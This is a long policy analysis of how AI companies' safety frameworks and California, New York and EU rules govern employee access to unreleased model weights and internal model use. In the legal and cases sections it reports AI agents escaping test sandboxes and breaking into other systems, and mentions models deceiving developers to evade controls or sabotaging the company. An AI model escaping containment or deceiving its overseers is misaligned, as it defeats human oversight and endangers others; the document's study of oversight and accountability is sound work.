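xAI (2025) last updated its previous framework on 30 December, and it discussed two major categories of risk. The current version, by xAI (2026), took effect six months later, on 30 June, and covers four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

In a one-sentence passage on weights, xAI says its measures include encryption, role-based access controls and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfer. It doesn't list the roles or say what each may do, so the controls could be strict or very loose.

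In a later sentence that sounds stronger, xAI says it manages access "through least-privilege principles, role-based authorization, and regular reviews". The surrounding paragraph is about protecting personal data and users' content, so this is mainly a promise to customers that employees won't browse their conversations. xAI may apply the same controls to unreleased models, but the sentence doesn't commit it to that.

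xAI does say that it designs its security with insiders in mind. It promises to keep a documented Security Goal, a statement of which attackers its defences should stop, and the list includes insider threats as well as state-sponsored attackers. It will review the goal at least once a year. Unlike Anthropic's 2025 standard, the goal doesn't exclude the most privileged insiders, but xAI, like OpenAI, doesn't say which insiders its defences should be able to stop.

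xAI relies more than the others on general security standards. It bases its practices on NIST 800-171, a United States government standard for organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and supports them with SOC 2 Type II evaluations. In a SOC 2 Type II evaluation, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. This is useful evidence that access controls exist and that somebody operates them. It isn't evidence that the company chose the right people. If xAI's rule were that every engineer may have the weights after a manager signs a form, the auditor would check for the signatures.

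xAI also says it will proceed with the development, marketing "and/or the use of the model" only if it finds the risks acceptable. Since it lists use separately from making a model available on the market, the promise could cover use by its own staff. But xAI performs the evaluations before the "wider deployment" of a model, and it commits to a full assessment only once a year, so staff might work with a new model for some time before anyone makes the judgement.

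### Meta and the models it won't release

Meta's current framework is the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, dated 7 April 2026. It replaced a February 2025 framework under which Meta would have stopped developing a model that reached the critical level. Meta may now continue developing such a model if it has adequate safeguards.

Meta rates a model moderate or lower, high, or critical, depending on how much it could contribute to a catastrophe. A high or critical rating triggers "heightened access controls to model weights", but Meta describes neither the heightened controls nor the ordinary ones. Its promise is weaker for critical models than for high ones, because the controls on critical models must prevent tampering and theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification that doesn't appear at the high level.

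Meta is unusually open about why access is hard to restrict. It says it can't strictly limit access to a critical model's weights while continuing to develop the model, because development "requires broader team interaction with the model". It therefore promises to continue development only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. This reasoning doesn't distinguish between access to the weights and use of the model. If RAND is right that most work doesn't require the weight files, a large team could keep working through a restricted interface. But the interface wouldn't reduce the risk if the danger came from what the team could do with the model's answers.

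One sentence in Meta's framework looks like a rule about unreleased models. When Meta tests how robust its safeguards are for models it isn't considering for open release, it will also take into account "the narrower availability of those models" and its defences against unauthorised access.

"Open release" here means publishing the weights for anyone to download. A model that runs inside WhatsApp isn't an open release, even though the public can use it. The sentence therefore covers Meta's public products as well as models that only its staff can use.

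It is also a reason to accept weaker safeguards. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain a model until it stops refusing, which a chat user can't do, so it makes sense to accept weaker safeguards for chat. By the same logic, Meta can count restricted access as part of the protection for a model that only staff can use. But the sentence doesn't require Meta to restrict access. If Meta judged safeguards adequate because only fifty researchers could use a model, and later opened the model to all its staff, the sentence wouldn't require a new test.

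Meta's examples of attackers also leave out its own staff. It tests product safeguards against people who use jailbreaks, and safeguards for published weights against people who can retrain the model. An employee with a helpful-only version wouldn't need to jailbreak or retrain it. Meta says it may create such versions for its tests, so some employees could have access to one.

### A test that could hold up internal use

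Meta's section on cybersecurity has a stronger provision. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and few defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model scores at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high for the planned deployment and won't go ahead until it has run harder tests, such as a complete break-in across a network of several machines.

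The 75% threshold is cautious because a model gets ten attempts at each challenge. If a model solves a challenge with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 0.13. A model that fails 87% of its attempts would therefore trigger the harder tests.

Meta's definition of deployment includes internal deployment, meaning models that are "exclusively available to Meta personnel", so the rule, read literally, makes staff wait too. In the earlier example, fifty researchers start using a model that can break into reasonably well-defended networks. At Meta, they would have to wait for the harder tests and, if the model kept its high rating after them, for safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't clearly impose either delay.

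There are good reasons not to rely on the literal reading. Meta warns that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment. In its section on chemical and biological weapons, it rules out only external deployment of a high-rated model without strong evidence that the safeguards work. It also counts training, fine-tuning and evaluation as development, so researchers could continue that work during the tests. Meta gives the 75% figure only as an example.

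Meta also tests models differently for internal use. For products, it adds software and tools that help the model perform at its best. For internal deployments and continuing development, it says it assesses "the base model". Meta's engineers are at least as likely as its customers to connect a model to such tools, so testing without them could underestimate what the staff version can do.

The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. Either can approve deployments, and one or both oversee the access controls for critical models.

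Meta promises to regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and, "as appropriate", to give the relevant authorities a summary. It doesn't promise to publish these internal-use reports. When Meta releases a model, it is supposed to publish a preparedness report, which should include evidence of risks from any earlier internal deployment and an overview of how Meta protects the weights from internal threats. If Meta never releases the model, it may never publish that report. Anthropic's 30-day rule is better in this respect because it can require a public analysis of a model that only staff can use.

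### NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver

METR's comparison shows which basic elements the remaining five companies include.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Weight security | Conditions for halting development | Conditions for halting deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No | No |
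| Naver | No | No | No | Yes |

METR's comparison doesn't establish that any of the five companies restricts its own employees. A "yes" for weight security is weak evidence of such limits, because METR defines weight security as measures to keep unauthorised actors away from the weights, and each company decides whom to authorise.

The details in the other columns affect what limiting staff access could achieve. G42 tracks biological threats and offensive cyber ability, and says a model past either threshold needs substantially stronger safeguards, so it has a point at which it could tighten access. Cohere has no such thresholds, and its framework deals largely with harms such as malware, discriminatory decisions and insecure code. Any access rule it has would presumably treat harmless and dangerous models alike. NVIDIA assigns risk according to a model's capabilities, intended use and degree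 of autonomy.

Magic called its capability levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models. Naver's is the only one of the twelve published frameworks in which METR found no weight security measures, although it covers loss of control, a risk that can arise before a company releases a model. Of the five, Naver's framework offers the least support for any limit on staff access.

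These documents are generally vague, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that this makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments.

### Developers without a framework

None of the twelve publishers is Chinese. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one: the Chinese developers 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

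These eight and the twelve publishers make up all twenty signatories, so the list does not cover companies that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Williams and Freund counted twelve publishers in 2026, the same number METR counted in December 2025, so there is little sign of newcomers.

### METR's example for an imaginary company

METR's website includes a 2025 framework that METR wrote from the point of view of a hypothetical developer. It could be mistaken for a company's own policy because it has the usual thresholds and commitments and uses "we" throughout. According to METR's *Published company policies*, METR's example drafts are illustrative and don't represent recommendations.

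The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is more specific about internal access than most real frameworks. Its fictional company limits "unmonitored internal access to model weights", so employees may have access if the company monitors it. The company also tracks every copy of the weights, prevents unnecessary access through interfaces, and guards against insiders, including AI systems.

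METR's proposal also calls for a light evaluation before the developer gives a model to new teams, grants it new tools or lets it run significant internal operations. The closest existing equivalent is OpenAI's review when a model leaves the research sandbox, but METR's test would be repeated as each new team gained access. A model that spread from its developers to the coding, security and legal teams would be tested three more times. This would address the gap in Meta's sentence about narrower availability.

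The strictest rule, on AI research, covers a model that succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or that more than doubles researchers' speed. Before staff use such a model, the developer must make a safety case that it won't sabotage the company or trigger an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities. A governance board and an outside organisation must both approve the case. Google also requires a safety case for some internal uses, but not outside approval.

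The draft is inconsistent about which models its security rules cover. In the summary, they cover any model at least as capable as one model with public weights, but in the body they cover only models that match or exceed all such models. A mediocre model would therefore be covered under the summary's wording but not the body's.

METR revised the draft on 18 November 2025, adding a section on reports about the risks of internal use. It also said that it doesn't believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. No company has promised to follow it, and because its developer is imaginary, it hasn't faced complaints from researchers about delays. It is useful here mainly because it shows that a company could write a test for each new team into its framework in a single line.

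### The other developers compared

| Developer | Version | What the company restricts | Are insiders covered? | Number or interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Weights of high-rated models, to core research, safety and security teams | Yes, from the high level | Preliminary tests at least every six months; none for access |
| Amazon | Undated; out by March 2025 | All model systems and data, to members of permission groups | Yes, through vetting and monitoring | New login at least daily |
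| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Weights, through unspecified roles | Yes, in its Security Goal | Yearly review of the goal; none for access |
| Meta | 2, 7 April 2026 | Weights of high and critical models; possibly internal use of strong cyber models until tested | Yes, through baseline controls on weights | Example test score of 75%; none for access |
| NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic | Out by March 2025 | Weights, against unauthorised access | Not clear from METR's comparison | Not clear from METR's comparison |
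| Naver | Out by March 2025 | No weight security, according to METR | Not clear from METR's comparison | Not clear from METR's comparison |

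## Laws that make the promises binding

Companies that break promises in their own safety frameworks have usually faced only criticism. California, New York and the European Union can now fine companies for breaking some of these promises. The two American laws require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but leave most of its content to the company. The EU also has a code of practice that specifies some of the content, including a list of controls on staff.

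According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, the most demanding state bills failed, and more modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law. That helps explain why neither state law sets a minimum standard for staff access.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties below apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Coverage begins with training, so the law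 applies even if the company doesn't release the model.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties" and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

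The law requires the company to write about these subjects but sets no standard for what it writes. Because a numerical cap is easier to breach than a vague promise, the law gives companies a reason to avoid numbers.

The law's definition of "deploy" covers only making a model available to third parties. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its staff use. Instead, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

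Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sold an unreleased model to a criminal group and nobody was hurt until the following year, the theft alone wouldn't start the 15-day clock. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

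Only the Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and negligible for the largest developers. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so if a company wrongly gave forty people access to the weights, a court might count that as one violation or as forty.

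A separate clause prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It isn't limited to the framework, so it could apply to a blog post describing access controls that don't exist. It excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It also probably wouldn't cover a promise the company intended to keep when it made it, so a chief executive who sincerely announced a 14-day wait and abandoned it a month later would be hard to penalise under this clause.

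The law also protects staff who report violations. A large developer must give employees responsible for managing critical safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer who notices that too many people have access to an unreleased model might not have that responsibility, but California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

### New York's RAISE Act

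New York's RAISE Act copies most of its text from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet enforceable.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law, but it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, a phrase that California's law doesn't use. That requirement might make a one-line passage on model weights harder to defend.

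Companies will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have to send it the same summaries of internal risk every three months, but will need the office's agreement to use a different schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years. Without one, they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine them $1,000 a day. The statement identifies the company and its main owners but doesn't list its models. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the framework and up to $3 million for each later one.

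The office can write rules, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require companies to report how many employees can access the weights of their best unreleased model. This power could eventually affect staff access more than any current provision of either state's law.

### The European code and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to METR, these duties normally apply to any company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act's wording is general, so Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to set out how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary, and METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google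 and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter.

Signatories promise to proceed with the development, marketing or use of a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also define a Security Goal that covers insiders. xAI's framework follows both passages closely, which suggests that its wording on "the use of the model" came from the EU.

The code's security measures apply both before and after release, but a signatory can skip them for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. It can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and phase measures in as its models become more capable.

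Parts of the code call for more access. Companies must give the teams that test for dangerous abilities adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They must also consider the security risk this creates and protect the tests accordingly. So barring every employee from the helpful-only version would be a poor way to comply.

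The code also requires lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, and gives user access as one example of what might define them. A company could set its trigger points so that it tests a model again each time a new team gets access, as METR proposed for its imaginary developer.

A company that breaks the code doesn't automatically break the law, and following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, or that refuses requests for information or access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

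| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Rule on unreleased weights | The company must describe its protections | The company must describe them "in detail" | Listed measures, or others that achieve the same objectives |
| Rule on internal use | Describe how the company manages the risk; summary every three months | Same, and the state must agree to any other schedule | Use the model only if its risks are acceptable |
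| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Companies get extra time to comply for older models.

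### OpenAI's wording beside the code's

The security table in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses nearly the same headings as the code's security appendix, so readers can compare the two line by line.

| Subject | Code's measure | OpenAI's text |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | A secure registry of every device and location that stores them | "Detailed logging"; no registry mentioned |
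| Copying to unmanaged devices | Access management, with alerts when it happens | Access controls and "continuous monitoring" |
| Encryption | At least 256-bit security, with keys in a dedicated hardware module | Encryption "at rest and in transit" |
| Decrypted weights | Only for legitimate use, and only in temporary memory | Not mentioned |
| Data centres | Entry for "required personnel only"; regular inspections | Access controls and inspections |
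| Interface access | Only required people and software; multi-factor authentication; a check at least every six months | "Authorized personnel"; "regular review" |
| Access without hardening | A limit on the number of people | Not mentioned |
| Vetting | Background checks on anyone who has, or might get, access to unreleased weights | All employees and contractors "screened" |
| Training for staff | How to recognise and report insider threats | "Regular training" |
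| The model as an insider | Sandboxes | Sandboxes, with restricted outgoing data by default |
| Sabotage | Checks of training data for tampering | Not mentioned |
| Testing of insider controls | Periodic integrity tests of staff | Red teaming and audits; no integrity tests mentioned |

The code's measures on weights and interface access contain only two numbers, 256-bit encryption and a six-month interval between access reviews, and OpenAI replaced both with general wording. The loss of the review interval matters more, since 256-bit encryption is standard anyway. If an engineer moved to the sales team the day after a review and nobody removed her access to an unreleased model, the next review under the code should catch this within six months. If OpenAI held its "regular" reviews every two years, she could keep access for nearly two years.

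A less obvious change is from "required" to "authorized". Under the code, companies should authorise only people who need access, in line with least privilege. OpenAI's wording doesn't include this condition.

The code calls for companies to limit how many people have access that isn't "hardened", though it doesn't set a number. Hardened access is protected by measures such as limits on how much output a user can extract. OpenAI left out the limit on the number of people.

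In other areas, OpenAI matches or exceeds the code. It lists approval by several people for access to the weights, which the code's measures don't include. Its screening covers all personnel, more people than the code requires, though "screened" might mean less than a background check. It also monitors internal activity for anomalies and limits outgoing data by default.

OpenAI also loosened some wording outside the security table. The code requires companies to give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, with exceptions that include models whose "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" haven't changed. OpenAI instead says it will decide every six months whether an update is needed, and it exempts models whose capabilities haven't "materially" changed. Affordances are what a model can do with its tools and permissions, so a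 model that gained write access to the company's code would have new affordances even if its test scores stayed the same. OpenAI does separately promise an update when new integrations into its own systems materially increase risk.

OpenAI also covers internal use more narrowly than California's law does. The law requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's risk process covers internal models only for that one risk. It leaves out misuse by an employee, which can still be a catastrophic risk under the law's definition. OpenAI could argue that its insider controls address such misuse, but no court has decided whether that would be enough.

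The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because the document is only a public summary of its EU framework. Signatories must give the AI Office the full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The full text may include the six-month interval. Even if it doesn't, OpenAI has to meet the measure or justify an alternative because it has signed the code.

In California, however, the same document is the framework itself, and the Attorney General can penalise OpenAI for failing to comply with it. The framework describes the interval only as "regular", so a lapse that might be evidence against OpenAI in the EU could be lawful in California.

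### Which document a regulator could use

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The Preparedness Framework contains the firmer language, such as "We will require" and the rule to halt development at the Critical level, but OpenAI didn't designate that document for regulators.

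Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control and the response to safety incidents. It is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so promises in that policy, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, don't automatically become legal duties in California.

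A regulator could try to use SB 53 to enforce voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The law defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy arguably fits that definition. Anthropic would reply that the law means the framework a company publishes in order to comply. That seems the more natural reading, because the same sentence requires companies to publish a framework and to comply with it. A regulator would have a stronger case under the clause on false statements, which applies to what a company says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

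Google's framework under the code is probably its Frontier Safety Framework. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon has almost the same title as the "Safety and Security Model Report" that the code requires before a release. If the Frontier Safety Framework is also Google's framework under California law, its optional wording would be hard to enforce, because a regulator couldn't easily penalise Google for lacking a measure that security level 2+ only "may include".

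Companies have a good reason to keep voluntary policies separate from compliance documents, because they would include fewer ambitious statements if any of them could lead to a fine. The compliance document is the better starting point for finding out what a company must do about staff access, though it is often less detailed.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper examined how these laws, and a proposed federal one, treat models that stay inside the company. They found three weaknesses.

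One weakness of the state laws is that neither defines "extensively", so it is unclear when the duties apply. The term "large-scale" creates much the same doubt in the companies' own frameworks. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is weaker still, because its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. The Act excludes research and testing before a company puts a system into service, but "putting into service" includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Kwon and Casper think that most models in operational use inside a company would be covered, because staff normally use them as part of a larger system with tools and permissions. The exemption for systems built solely for scientific research shouldn't apply to a model that speeds up commercial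 development. This reading is persuasive but untested, and they limit it to internal use in the EU. A company whose staff used a model only in San Francisco could also argue that the Act doesn't apply there.

Another weakness is that a company assesses a model at one point in time, while an internal model can change every day. Engineers might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March it could be much more capable, even if nobody considered any single change material. Both the EU and the states mostly let the company decide which changes are material.

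Regulators still can't see which internal models exist. An internal model doesn't generate the complaints, reviews and independent tests that a public product does. New York's disclosure statements will identify developers but not their models. Officials in California and New York get summaries, not the underlying test data, and have no independent way to verify them, whereas nuclear regulators have inspectors on site. The EU's detailed model reports are due when a company puts a model on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mainly gets the company's general framework.

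Kwon and Casper's point about visibility matters most for staff access. A court or a regulation can settle what an undefined term means, but only if someone outside the company first learns that there is something to dispute.

### A proposed standard for internal risk reports

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single report format for all three legal regimes. Developers would write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that the use is safe.

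The reports would cover models that misbehave on their own and insiders who misuse, steal or alter a model. For each threat, the company would give evidence about means, motive and opportunity. For insiders, the evidence on means would include how much help the model gives compared with public models. The evidence on motive would cover vetting and records of security violations. The evidence on opportunity would cover monitoring, access controls and the number of people with access at each tier.

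The current laws don't require companies to report how many people have each kind of access to their models. A company could report, for example, that 40 people can reach the weights of its best model, 300 can use the helpful-only version and 6,000 can use the ordinary one. If the second figure rose to 3,000 in the next report, a regulator would know to ask why.

The proposal would also inform California sooner, because companies would report when internal use starts. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Six weeks can easily fall between two quarterly summaries, so California might learn about a model's internal use only after the company had announced the model.

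The paper describes existing law somewhat generously. According to the paper, all three regimes require internal risk reports describing safeguards and remaining risks, but SB 53 requires only "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use and doesn't specify what an assessment must contain. The paper acknowledges that companies have a lot of discretion, that the state laws set no minimum standard, and that its proposal goes beyond legal requirements.

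They also recommend giving regulators the information about insiders in a confidential annex, because publishing it could help a malicious employee. This makes sense for details of monitoring and detection, but it's less convincing for headcounts, since a dishonest engineer gains little from learning that she is one of 40 people with access. Companies could publish those totals and keep the rest confidential.

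### The cases so far

Three authorities have acted against AI companies over safety in 2026 or are preparing to. None of these actions appears to be mainly about limits on which employees may use a model.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That allegation concerns how OpenAI contained its models, and the state could make it without relying on any published promise. To win on SB 53's framework clause, the state would have to show that OpenAI didn't follow its own published framework.

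The state could argue that OpenAI hadn't done what it described, because the agents got out of their test environment. The most useful sentence for that argument would be in OpenAI's row on insider threats, published less than two months before the break-in: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." OpenAI would have a fairly strong reply, that the sentence describes a control and doesn't guarantee a result. An access provision could therefore matter in the case, but this one restricts models, not staff. It isn't clear from the reported allegation that the state relies on it.

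The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It is investigating both companies but hasn't publicly accused either of breaking an access promise.

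The agency could act against a company for breaking its published framework, even a voluntary one, because it has authority over deceptive business practices. It has long treated a company's failure to follow its own privacy policy as deception, and it could apply the same reasoning to a safety policy, including the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate from their compliance frameworks. It would probably have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for a claim about protecting customers' conversations than for one about who can access unreleased weights.

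The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. Both companies also signed the code, whose measures on insider threats cover models as well as people and include sandboxes around models. The Commission could therefore ask whether the companies' sandboxes met the code's objective on insider threats. It could also request the full frameworks and security measures that the public can't see.

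But the Commission may first have to establish that the law applies. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Kwon and Casper identified the same uncertainty, but it is harder to resolve here because the agents were being tested, not doing the company's ordinary work. If the lawyers are right, the fines of up to 3% of turnover wouldn't apply to tests of unreleased models, even if a company contained the models badly.

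## How outsiders can check the promises, and how companies can change them

The reports that companies must give regulators contain little about staff access, so a broken access promise would usually have to come to light some other way. For example, the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic has promised to maintain require a second person's approval before an employee opens a model's weights. If engineers opened an unreleased model's weights without that approval for a month, customers wouldn't notice, because the products they use would work as before. The lapse would become known only if Anthropic reported it, or if an outside evaluator or an employee found it and was free to tell someone.

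### What companies publish about themselves

The system card a developer publishes with a new model describes the model's tests and safeguards, and sometimes includes facts about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosures that staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, and that the company set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before wide internal deployment. But the public gets such facts only when a model is released. A model that stays inside the company needs no system card, and a card may omit internal work unrelated to the model it describes. Similarly, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to publishing test results only for major deployments.

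Anthropic's Risk Reports aren't tied to model releases. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section of about a page on the review that precedes internal deployment and an appendix of more than seven pages on how the company monitors internal use. The difference in length fits Anthropic's general preference for monitoring staff over restricting them. Less than a page of the appendix covers the security of the model weights.

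If Anthropic discovered the month of missing approvals and considered it noteworthy, it would have to mention it in its next Risk Report, because it has promised to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described, including temporary ones. Each report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after that. If the engineers started skipping approvals the day after the date a report covers, the public might not read about it for about seven months.

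Anthropic can also redact the passage. Since July it has had to disclose every redaction and aim to give a brief reason, so readers would know that something was missing, but they might learn only that it concerned security. Google publishes safety reports on its models, but its framework doesn't commit it to regular public reports on models only its staff can use.

### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

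Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. The public version is significantly redacted if someone who read only that version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

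The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only the redactions Anthropic needs to meet legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the public redactions hide anything relevant to the reviewer's disagreements. Reviewers can't reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

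These are good terms, but the reviewer is reviewing a document, and if Anthropic left the missing approvals out of it, the reviewer would have to ask the right question to find them. In a 2025 review of a pilot Risk Report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An interview might reveal the missing approvals if the employee knew about them and METR asked how engineers get access to the weights.

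Whether Anthropic now has to commission such a review is unclear. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

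The two statements are compatible, because the threshold covers a doubling of progress that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. But the rule on external review concerns models, so Anthropic could argue that it has no highly capable model yet and that the review isn't mandatory. That argument would be awkward, since Anthropic has just told investors it passed the threshold. According to its text, the threshold is also meant to match the definition of a highly capable model, which favours a review. METR has reviewed several Risk Reports in the past year without the policy requiring it, so the question mostly affects whether Anthropic could refuse a review later.

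### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who work inside the company could check access promises much more directly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, partly to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. They can talk to employees and follow decisions about building and deploying models, so they could look at how engineers actually obtain the weights instead of reading Anthropic's description.

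In October Anthropic extended the arrangement to METR. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic, which can't veto the publication of their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic therefore can't stop METR from reporting a problem with the company's access controls, but it may be able to remove the details that show how serious the problem is.

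Funding is a weakness of the scheme. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A consulting firm that hopes to sell evaluation to other AI companies has reasons to be both rigorous and agreeable. METR, a nonprofit, has less to gain from pleasing the company it evaluates.

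Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its arrangement with these evaluators isn't in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic could end it without the board approval required to change the policy. Public pressure would discourage that. Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that embedded evaluators be a legal requirement.

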